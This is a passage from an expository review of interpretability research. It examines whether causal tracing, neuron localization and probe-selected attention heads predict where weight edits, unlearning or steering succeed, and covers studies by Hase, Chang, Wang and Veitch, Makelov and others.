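Robustness is the condition that developers control most directly, since they choose the tests, and a diagnosis can help them choose even when it doesn't determine where to edit. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small picks out the right name by detecting which name occurs twice and choosing the other. They predicted that repeating the right name as well would confuse the model, and inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, given enough effort, but they used the circuit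 to choose which prompts to try. Developers need prompts of this kind to find out whether an edit holds.

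## Fact-by-fact comparisons of tracing results and edit success

If tracing shows where to edit, editing a given layer should work better on facts with strong tracing effects at that layer than on facts with weak ones. Averages over many facts can't test this, because tracing effects and edit success can both be highest in the middle layers on average even if the facts with the strongest tracing effects there are no easier to edit there. Hase and colleagues therefore measured tracing effects and edit success for each fact separately.

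### The comparison in GPT-J

They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 prompts that GPT-J completed with the true answer, so that there was knowledge in the model to locate. For each fact and layer, they restored the clean outputs of five neighboring MLP layers in the noised run. They took the largest effect over the prompt's tokens and expressed it as a share of what the noise had removed:

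tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

In the Space Needle example, raising the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.462 would score 0.5, because it recovers half of what the noise removed.

They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 28, counting from 1) and computed the rewrite score, which is the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. For example, raising that probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

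ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the 652 facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME still achieved an average rewrite score of 99% when editing layer 6, which gives some reason to doubt that tracing shows where to edit.

At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts that traced more strongly to the layer were slightly harder to overwrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the rewrite scores from all layers, in which the edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. A regression using both, with a separate slope for tracing at each layer, explained 94.8%.

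### Little variation left to predict

The 94.7% of variance explained by layer probably reflects little more than ROME's failure at the last tested layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at the other eight, and the figure doesn't show that the choice among them matters much for this score. Suppose the average was 0.98 at those eight layers and 0 at layer 28. Differences between layers would then contribute a variance of 0.98² × 1/9 × 8/9 ≈ 0.095. The layer-only regression had a typical error of 0.073, which adds 0.073² ≈ 0.005 within layers. Layer would then explain 0.095/0.100, or about 95%, of the total variance, which matches the reported figure.

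A more informative measure is the share of the remaining variance that tracing explains, which is 0.1 of 5.3 percentage points, or about 2%. That is still very little, but when nearly every edit succeeds, edits differ so little in success that even a good predictor could look useless. Hase and colleagues had tuned each editing method to keep its rewrite score at or below 99%, but ROME was still close to the ceiling.

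The correlation at layer 6 also compares different facts. A fact that the model has learned well might both show a strong tracing effect and be hard to overwrite, which would produce a negative correlation even if the traced layer were the best place to edit each fact. Comparing layers within each fact would remove this problem.

### Editing problems that resemble tracing

Tracing restores a true answer on a noised prompt, whereas the standard use of ROME inserts a false answer on a clean one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, to see whether the two would agree once their aims were more alike. One of their prompts is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which should end in "Spain". The original problem, *error injection*, raises the probability of "Sweden". The others work as follows:

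- *Tracing reversal* raises the probability of whatever the model outputs when noise obscures the subject.
- *Fact erasure* lowers the probability of "Spain".
- *Fact amplification* raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- *Fact forcing* adds noise to the subject and raises the probability of "Spain" on that noised input. It has little practical use, but it has the same input and the same goal as tracing.

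They tested four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and fine-tuning of one or five MLP layers with a cap on how much any weight could change. The five-layer methods could edit exactly the layers that tracing had restored. The table shows the share of variance in rewrite score explained by the edit layer alone, then by the edit layer and tracing effect together.

| Editing problem | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
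|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 94.7% → 94.8% | 67.7% → 67.8% | 75.6% → 75.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4% → 31.0% | 21.2% → 21.8% | 6.7% → 6.7% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Fact erasure | 85.7% → 85.8% | 92.5% → 92.5% | 64.3% → 64.6% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Fact amplification | 88.0% → 88.0% | 90.5% → 90.6% | 38.3% → 39.3% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | 42.2% → 42.5% | 34.5% → 35.4% | 69.7% → 72.4% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

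These results answer much of the objection about missing variation. With MEMIT in error injection, the edit layer leaves about 32 percentage points of the variation in edit success unexplained, and tracing accounts for 0.1 of them. With ROME in tracing reversal, the edit layer leaves about 70 points unexplained, and tracing accounts for fewer than 2. Tracing never adds more than 0.3 points in erasure, the problem where knowing a fact's location would seem most useful.

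The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from fact forcing with fine-tuning of five layers. The edit layer had left 36.6 points unexplained, so tracing accounted for about 9% of the remainder, roughly what a correlation of 0.3 within each layer would give. This relationship is real but too weak to give a developer much guidance. Hase and colleagues concluded that even in this case it's better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle MLP layer.

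Fact forcing differs from fact amplification only in the noise on the subject, so the noise presumably connects tracing to editing here. This fits the formal condition that a diagnosis and a repair must concern the same inputs. Tracing measures how the model recovers an answer when noise obscures the subject, while a developer usually wants to repair the model's behavior on prompts without noise.

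### Other scores, models and ways of locating facts

Facts might be so spread out that an edit at any layer reaches part of what the model stores. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect for ROME then raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. They also found little or no relationship when they:

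- used GPT-2 XL instead of GPT-J;
- used ZSRE, a dataset of questions rather than unfinished sentences;
- located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them;
- restored ten layers at a time instead of five;
- measured tracing only at the subject's last token, where ROME edits.

Another weakness of the rewrite score is that it counts only the original prompt. An edit can score perfectly and still fail when the prompt is reworded, and it was on rewordings that editing the traced path of the two-path network worked better than editing the idle one. The paraphrase score is therefore the more relevant test. The edit layer also explained less of its variance, only 27.9% for ROME, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. The largest gain from adding tracing, for any problem and method, was 2.7 points on paraphrases and 2.0 on neighboring subjects. When Hase and colleagues averaged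 the three scores for ROME, stronger tracing effects were associated with slightly worse edits at most layers.

These results make it unlikely that the relationship is weak only because the score is easy to do well on. But the paraphrases always kept the subject's exact wording, and a robust edit has to pass harder tests. After ROME changes which city GPT-2 XL names as a country's capital, the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt more than 96% of the time but applies the change to the reversed statement only about a quarter of the time. An edit's location might matter more for tests like this. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) raises a similar concern, that edits to components found by tracing the output may be less robust when someone extracts the fact in another way.

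The best layer to edit also depends on the measure of success. Hase and colleagues tested how well the edited model still predicted descriptions of the subject it had written before the edit, such as text following "Paris is a". Edits to later layers generally did better on this measure, the opposite of the trend on most other measures.

The paper lists its remaining limits. Both models are small by current standards, and all the prompts are short, in English, and about relations between a subject and an object. The results could differ for other kinds of knowledge, larger models or other localization methods.

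### Why edits work where the fact does not seem to be

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because information about a subject builds up gradually through the network. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The idle path in the two-path network is the simplest example.

They saw a difficulty with this idea. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. The findings of Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* help explain this. They moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Swapping whole layers may do damage because the layers compute different things, even though a vector that promotes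 "Paris" could have much the same effect at any of several layers.

There is also evidence that models already store some facts more than once. *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, by Chen, Cao and colleagues, describes distinct sets of neurons that can each store the same fact. These sets also help store other facts, so erasing every copy of one fact would risk damaging others.

The other explanation is that tracing shows where activations carry factual information during a run, while editing requires knowing where a change would best alter the information the model expresses. If so, the tracing results may be entirely correct, and Hase and colleagues credit them with revealing the role of early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. ROME works better on average at that token than at others, although Hase and colleagues note that a comparison across individual facts would be stronger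 evidence that tracing predicts the best token.

If this is right, a successful edit at a traced location is not extra evidence for the trace. The work on ROME and many other earlier studies had used edits as such evidence.

### Locating memorized text and deleting it

One way to check a localization method without relying on edits is to use a model in which the right location is known. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created such models by choosing a small random set of MLP neurons and training only their output weights until the model had memorized a new sentence. They used 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, and made a separate copy of the model for each. They scored each localization method by recall, the share of the chosen neurons that it identified.

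They compared five methods. The simplest ranks neurons by how active they are, and another switches neurons off one at a time. A third is the gradient method that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. The last two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. They learn a mask over all the neurons at once, keeping as few as possible while the model still reproduces the text. All five did far better than chance. Hard Concrete did best, with recall above 80% in three of four models when the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and the method could select 0.5%.

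Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on passages that models had memorized during ordinary training, where nobody knows the right location. They switched off the neurons that a method had named and measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they switched off 0.5% of the neurons:

| How the neurons were chosen | Change in accuracy on the target passage | Change on other memorized passages |
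|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 points | −14.7 points |
| Slimming | −48.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gradient method | −32.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Most active neurons | −26.8 points | −8.1 points |
| Random neurons | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |

Localization helped with the correction here, since switching off the same number of random neurons did almost nothing. Methods that did better on the benchmark for finding planted text also did better on the one for deleting natural text.

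This doesn't contradict the results from GPT-J, because localization is more likely to help with deleting text than with replacing a fact. Switching off a neuron can only remove what it contributes, so a neuron that contributes nothing is useless for deletion. Replacing a fact requires adding something new, which can be done even in a part of the network that contributed nothing before. For example, the researchers picked the neurons for the planted sentences at random, and training still stored the text in them. Deletion by ablation is also closer to the diagnosis than a ROME edit is, because ablation and the diagnosis both remove neurons and measure the effect on the same passage.

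Hase and colleagues found that tracing had almost no benefit for erasing facts by editing weights, a task less closely tied to the diagnosis. According to *LACUNA* (2026), Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a similar negative conclusion about unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model.

The planted locations are also not fully certain. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trained weights may not contribute to the memorized sentence, so a method could lose points for correctly leaving them out. *LACUNA* adds that the training updated the selected weights without balancing this against general language modeling.

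Deleting a passage without harming others was harder. Hard Concrete erased the most, but it removed only about four points from the target for each point it removed from other passages, compared with more than six for the gradient method. In GPT-2 XL, the damage tended to affect related passages. Removing the neurons for one mailing address also impaired the model's memory of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another in a similar way. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method had failed to find neurons specific to the passage or whether the model uses the same neurons for related passages, in which case no perfect location exists.

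*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides evidence that shared structure causes at least some of this damage. Its experiments vary only the model, keeping the data and unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms, models consistently lose less of what they should retain when their representations of different knowledge overlap less. A developer can therefore know exactly where a model stores a piece of knowledge and still be unable to remove it without damaging other knowledge.

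### Locations that shift with the wording

Tracing might also predict edits poorly because its result for a fact can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents an interactive tool for tracing and editing, gives some examples. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traces to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. The location of the Space Needle traces to layer 18 or 14, depending on the wording. These are a few examples, not a systematic count, but they show the difficulty for a method like ROME, which must choose one layer for all wordings. Differences in wording can't explain why tracing failed to predict the rewrite score, because Hase and colleagues traced and edited with the same prompt, but they might help explain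 why it failed to predict success on paraphrases.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured this instability for neurons, in GPT-2 and in two of Meta's later models, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For each wording of a fact they located the knowledge neurons, and then computed

consistency = (number of neurons found for more than one wording) / (number found for any wording)

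Facts with consistency scores below a fixed threshold counted as inconsistent. Three localization methods all classified the same 77% of facts as inconsistent in LLaMA3-8B, versus 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. The threshold is a matter of judgment, and even the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8B had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19. Most of the neurons found for a typical fact were therefore found for only one wording of it.

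They then erased facts in LLaMA3-8B by zeroing the weights of the neurons found for one wording. On that wording, the erasure worked about equally well for consistent facts (0.28) and inconsistent ones (0.34). On other wordings, it scored 0.30 for consistent facts but only 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Zeroing the neurons found for every wording raised that 0.04 to 0.40, but it also lowered the score on unrelated questions from 0.90 to 0.50 and increased the model's perplexity by 105%, compared with 5% when only one wording's neurons were zeroed.

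In this comparison, agreement between the neurons located under different wordings of a fact did predict how well a correction would generalize. Part of the result is almost automatic, since zeroing neurons that two wordings share will affect both. A developer can still use it by locating a fact under several wordings before editing and treating disagreement as a warning. This agreement appears to be more informative than how strongly any one wording points to the neurons.

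Finding the same neuron every time doesn't guarantee that changing it will change the model's choice of word. The search for knowledge neurons also works on grammar, where it finds one neuron for "these" and "those" in every sentence pair containing either word. Setting that neuron to zero lowers the probability of plural words and raises that of most singular ones. But suppressing neurons found this way reduces the model's accuracy at choosing the right word by at most 5.2 percentage points, because the shift is usually too small to change which word is most probable.

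Developers of editing methods still use average tracing results to choose layers in newer models. *Moir* (2026) selects the seven consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect, which are layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. These layers may work well, as layer 6 did in GPT-J, but only comparison with edits at other layers could show that tracing helped identify good ones.

*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules, which take more than a short prompt to express, in models that include Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The tracing effects for a rule's formula and its description in words peak in earlier layers, while those for particular instances of the rule peak in middle layers. The method therefore edits different groups of layers for the different forms. If a rule does depend on several groups of layers, editing only one could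 correct the formula but leave the instances wrong.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Even within one wording, a fact rarely depends on a single small part of the model. Chang and colleagues removed the same number of neurons from GPT-2 XL in two ways, either 0.1% from each of 47 layers or all from one layer. Spreading the removal across layers erased much more of the target passage. The first layer was the only one where removal did comparable damage, but it also badly affected other passages. Effects measured one neuron at a time poorly predicted the effect of removing many together, as one would expect if some neurons compensate for others.

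In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion about facts, finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But when they looked at what each neuron adds to the output, as well as what activates it, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. So even when a fact is spread across many neurons, it can be possible to identify the contributions that lead to the answer.

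Their example of a single neuron shows why this may not be enough for a repair. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 adds support for the token "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's role is easy to describe, but switching it off to change the model's answer about the software would also weaken support for the right answer about the Gospel, and other neurons could still supply "John" in both cases.

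## Successful edits at random locations as a test of localization

Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely predicted where an edit would work. Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, taking a successful edit at one part of a model as evidence that the behavior was located there. To test this inference, they need to try edits at other parts.

### Steering toward truthful answers

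The best-known case is the steering method that Wang and Veitch reproduced in Alpaca-7B. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed it after noticing a gap between LLaMA-7B's activations and its answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Probes on the activations could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's answers. Probes on many of the 1,024 attention heads did no better than chance, but the probe on the best head reached 83.3%. A probe that read all the heads together reached only 84.4%.

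Li and colleagues therefore steered only the heads with the most accurate probes. In Alpaca, the score for truthfulness multiplied by informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. In LLaMA-7B, where they settled on 48 heads, they also compared several vectors and choices of heads, tuning the strength for each:

| Vector added | Heads | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30.5% |
| Random direction | Chosen by probe | 31.2% |
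| The probe's own weights | Chosen by probe | 34.8% |
| Difference between average activations | Chosen by probe | 42.3% |
| Difference between average activations | All | 35.4% |

The direction mattered, and steering a few heads worked better than steering all of them. Li and colleagues concluded that a subset of heads seemed to play "an outsized role" in truthfulness. But none of these comparisons steered an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

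### Finding the best edit for each set of heads

Wang and Veitch added that comparison. They took the 16 heads with the most accurate probes in Alpaca-7B and drew 16 random sets of the same size. They built steering vectors the same way for every set and tried a range of strengths. The chosen heads scored far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

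The random heads also had worse vectors, so this result is weaker evidence that the chosen heads are special than it looks. If a probe can't separate truthful from untruthful answers in a head, the two average activations there are nearly the same, and the difference between them is mostly noise. Steering along that difference is much like steering along a random direction, which raised LLaMA-7B's score by only 0.7 points. The same activation statistics were used to choose the heads and build the vectors, so the comparison could not separate the effect of a bad location from that of a bad vector. Dai and colleagues' control with random neurons has a similar weakness, because their edit does little in a neuron that is inactive on the prompt.

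Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They paired each question x with a truthful answer y⁺ and an untruthful one y⁻, and trained the edit with a preference objective called IPO, which minimizes

[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2τ)]²

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities that the model gives an answer before and after the edit. The constant τ sets how far training should go. At τ = 0.1, one of the values used, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the truthful answer over the untruthful one by e⁵, or about 148.

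The edit itself was a rank-one update to the matrix W that carries a layer's head outputs o into the residual stream. Such an update amounts to steering with an input-dependent strength, but the vector it adds doesn't belong to any particular head. To confine the edit, they wrote that vector as W·β and set β to zero for every head outside the chosen set:

change in the residual stream = ⟨a, o⟩ · Σ W_h·β_h, summed over the chosen heads

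The reference update, trained on all heads in all layers, gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the original steering. An update trained on only the 16 heads chosen by probes did about as well. Updates trained on the random sets of heads, which had mostly failed with the original vectors, often did as well.

Sixteen heads might give an optimizer enough freedom to produce almost any behavior, so Wang and Veitch repeated the test on 24 randomly chosen single heads. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as training all heads. If the sample is typical, the same would be true of about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads, though with a sample this small the number could plausibly be as low as 70 or as high as 430. None of the five had high probe accuracy, but 24 random draws would include on average only 0.4 of the 16 heads with the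 best probes. The result therefore shows that an edit can succeed without high probe accuracy, but not that heads with accurate probes are no better than others. The other 19 heads fell short, so location made some difference.

### What the truthfulness result supports

The experiment covers one seven-billion-parameter model, one dataset and one behavior. This single counterexample is enough to refute the general rule that a successful edit shows where a behavior is located, but not to estimate how often the rule fails.

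The edits were also less local than they might appear. Only what the edit writes is restricted, and its strength, ⟨a, o⟩, depends on the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use truth-related information from a neighboring head whose probe is accurate. Wang and Veitch mention that the strength could be constant, but they let it vary to come close to the best edit. A test of location would be cleaner if it limited both what the edit reads and what it writes.

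The original vectors still provide some evidence about the chosen heads. They come from existing differences between the model's activations on true and false answers, and adding them at the chosen heads changed what the model wrote. The optimizer could instead create a new route from these heads to the output, much as a developer could put a correction on the idle path of the two-path network. Both edits can make answers more truthful, but they support different conclusions about how the model worked before the edit.

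The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage over random ones on multiple-choice scores, even with the optimized edits. These scores compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, and the probes were also trained on activations from fixed answers. So the advantage appeared on the measure most similar to the diagnosis, as it did when Hase and colleagues added noise to the subject of a fact before editing. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads might matter for what the model "knows" without being special for what it generates, but caution that they haven't shown this.

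Whether optimized edits at random heads also work beyond TruthfulQA is a separate question. Li and colleagues applied their original vectors, without retuning, to three other question sets. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. A similar test of the optimized edits could show whether those at the chosen heads generalize better than those at random heads.

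### Heads that a model needs but that steer no better

Wang and Veitch could see no useful sense in which a behavior is localized to a set of heads if editing them controls it no better than editing random heads. But those might still be the heads that the model normally uses to produce the behavior.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, found such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. They selected 100 heads in each of 12 ways, based on how strongly the heads attend to the part of an image that a question is about. For every selection they drew random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and put them all through two tests:

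- In the steering test, the model sees four photographs in a grid, and the researchers force the heads to attend to one of them. The score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right photograph, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one.
- In the masking test, they stop the heads from attending to the image at all. The score is the resulting drop in the right answer's probability, minus the drop when the image doesn't match the question.

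None of the 12 selections steered significantly better than its random sets, but at least one scored far higher than its random sets on masking. That selection scored 0.148 on steering, where its random sets averaged 0.147, and 0.126 on masking, where they averaged −0.001. Its masking score was 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets.

The steering result may depend on how strong the intervention was. Kadir and Sonntag used the default strength from earlier work, which adds 10,000 to the heads' raw attention scores and so leaves almost no attention for other parts of the image. A pilot with weaker steering suggested that several of the chosen sets of heads differ from random ones. A very strong intervention can hide differences between locations, as a flexible optimizer can.

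*Look at Where You Think* (2026) also found that a model needed the heads the paper had chosen. When Qwen3.5-4B had to answer visual questions without reasoning first, ablating eight probe-selected heads lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%. Ablating random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 52.6%.

Steering random heads does not always work as well as steering selected ones. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) selects heads by how much they contribute directly to the output when a model receives conflicting instructions. Steering a random half of all heads worked substantially worse in every setting and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads the method rejected was worse still, and in some settings worse than no steering. The selection method may explain the gap, since a head's contribution to the output is closer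 to a measure of control than a probe's accuracy is. As in Wang and Veitch's first comparison, though, a gap under one steering method doesn't establish what the best edit at each location could achieve.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering the heads whose activations best separated two classes of reasoning had no consistent advantage over steering random heads on 512 test problems. This is weaker evidence against localization, because comparing locations reveals little when the edit doesn't work at any of them. Steering had no consistently beneficial effect at any tested position, and reversing the vectors did not reliably reverse the outcome.

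### Patches that open a new path

The same problem arises with diagnostic interventions once an optimizer helps to choose them. Researchers often want to find a direction inside a component, rather than the whole component, that carries a piece of information. They can patch along one direction v, of length 1, by changing only the activation's projection on it:

patched activation = a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B)·v

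Here a_A and a_B are the activations in the two runs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the v whose patches best produce the intended change in output. Researchers have taken a successful patch as evidence that the model uses v to represent the information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network that only copies its input to show how this can go wrong. The network turns its input x into three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The first activation has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the input reaches the output only through the third.

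Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 5 in the first run and 1 in the second, so the patch raises it by 4, adding 2 to each part. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch worked without changing h₃. The difference between the runs came from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, but patching along this direction also changed h₂, which does affect the output but is constant on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant.

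They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of picking the right name to finish a sentence. They used DAS to find a direction representing which of the two names comes first, once in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the percentage of the gap between the two names' scores that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

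| Patch | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part ignored by the matrices that read it | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carries information that the model uses. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the ignored part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Training can't have stored the names' positions in random weights, so this is good evidence that the search can create a path.

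They also connected the effect to fact editing. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an intervention along one direction closely approximated ROME's edits. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, the intervention's rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit is meant to change the model, so it can still succeed by working through a dormant path. Such paths offer a mechanism for what Hase and colleagues found.

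### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label "illusion". Their main objection is that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so a direction that faithfully represents a piece of information can also have a component that has no effect on that output.

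They made the point with the same small network. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the path the network really uses. Removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and in their calculation a patch along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the real path. However, their calculation doesn't rescale the remainder to length 1. With rescaling, the patch gives 5, but so does a patch along the rescaled remainder of the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. So in this network, neither calculation lets the test distinguish the dormant path from the real one.

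Wu and colleagues also questioned the experiments. The MLP patch made GPT-2 give the other name in only 4.2% of cases, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time, and they took this as a failure to find anything. A large relative change in scores can also mean little. Lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the gap between the two answers without changing which one the model gives. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the gap is a lot for one component, because several components usually share a task and three such effects together would change the answer.

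In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction might only make the model return one particular answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences used different names and templates from the training sentences.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues' search also found the name position in the residual stream after layer 8, where patches produced the intended name 70% of the time, against 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can succeed through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that finding a part of the patched direction that the model ignores is not enough to identify such a path, and gave reasons to doubt that the effect in the MLP was large enough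 to mislead anyone who checked the model's answers.

### How often optimizers use dormant paths

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew which paths an ordinary model uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behavior under an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, the largest with seven billion parameters. Most were units with a threshold slightly above the highest value any test prompt produced. They stayed at zero on all the prompts and left the models' behavior unchanged, but an intervention that pushed activations further could activate them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful patches had depended on them.

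Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with pathways of this kind. When the task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with the right pronoun, 81–100% of the successful edits worked mainly through those pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Gradient descent therefore often finds a planted shortcut instead of the model's own mechanism, though not where the model's own signal is easier to use.

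They also checked unmodified models by forcing later neurons to stay within their natural ranges and measuring how much of the patch's effect disappeared. For standard patching methods, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on unusual neuron activity. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred DAS from the most important directions, about 30% of its successes on the verb task appeared to depend heavily on such activity.

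These results partly support both sides. Optimizers exploit dormant paths when they are available, but little evidence suggests that ordinary patches depend on them on simple tasks. The second finding is less certain because the check can miss dormant paths. When Liu and Chen planted paths that kept every neuron within its natural range and changed only the combination of values, the check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on them.

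### Controls for an edit used as evidence

Anyone who offers a successful edit as evidence of location needs to compare it with edits to many random sets of parts, each with the same number of parts in the same layers as the chosen set. If b of R random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1). The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.5 with one random set, 0.048 with 20 and 0.004 with 250. Kadir and Sonntag's individual random sets had steering scores from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing against only one could have made almost any selection look good or bad.

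Each location should also get its own optimized edit, with the same training data, number of adjustable weights and tuning of strength. Otherwise the chosen location may do better only because the editing method suits it. If the edits succeed at every location, researchers can reduce their allowed strength or size until some fail. Success with a much smaller edit is stronger evidence that a location is special than matching the other locations at full strength.

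A control with random weights shows how much the optimizer can achieve by itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a search with no limit on its complexity can match any algorithm to any neural network. In its experiments, such searches scored nearly perfectly even on untrained networks. A high score is therefore informative only if the same search does worse on an untrained network.

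To claim that the model normally relies on a location, researchers also need to ablate it and compare the damage with that from ablating random sets. They should check that the damage is specific to the behavior. Kadir and Sonntag checked this using sets meant to harm the model in general, including whole layers and up to 400 random heads. These sets scored at most 0.025 on masking.

Researchers can penalize optimized patches for producing activity that doesn't occur on natural inputs. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen's penalty cut the share of successful patches that worked through the more visible planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while patches still succeeded 87–89% of the time. The penalty helped much less when they barred the search from using the model's own direction for the task. Patches then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of the successes still came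 through the planted pathways.

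## Trials that train only the located parts of a model

Wang and Veitch gave every set of heads its own optimized edit, and random heads often worked as well as chosen ones. Other researchers have made a similar comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. They locate the components that matter for a behavior, freeze everything else and train only the located weights. Each step of gradient descent becomes

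W → W − η·(m ⊙ G)

where G is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. The mask m has a 1 for each located weight and a 0 for each frozen one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

To judge the result, researchers can train two more copies of the model, one with every weight trainable and one with only an equal number of randomly chosen components trainable. Freezing most of a model limits how much training can damage its other abilities, and this happens to some extent whichever parts are frozen. Training the located parts could therefore beat full training even if the diagnosis didn't help. Suppose training the located parts corrects 80% of errors, training random parts 78% and training the whole model 70%. Eight of the ten points gained over full training then come from freezing weights, and two from knowing which ones to train.

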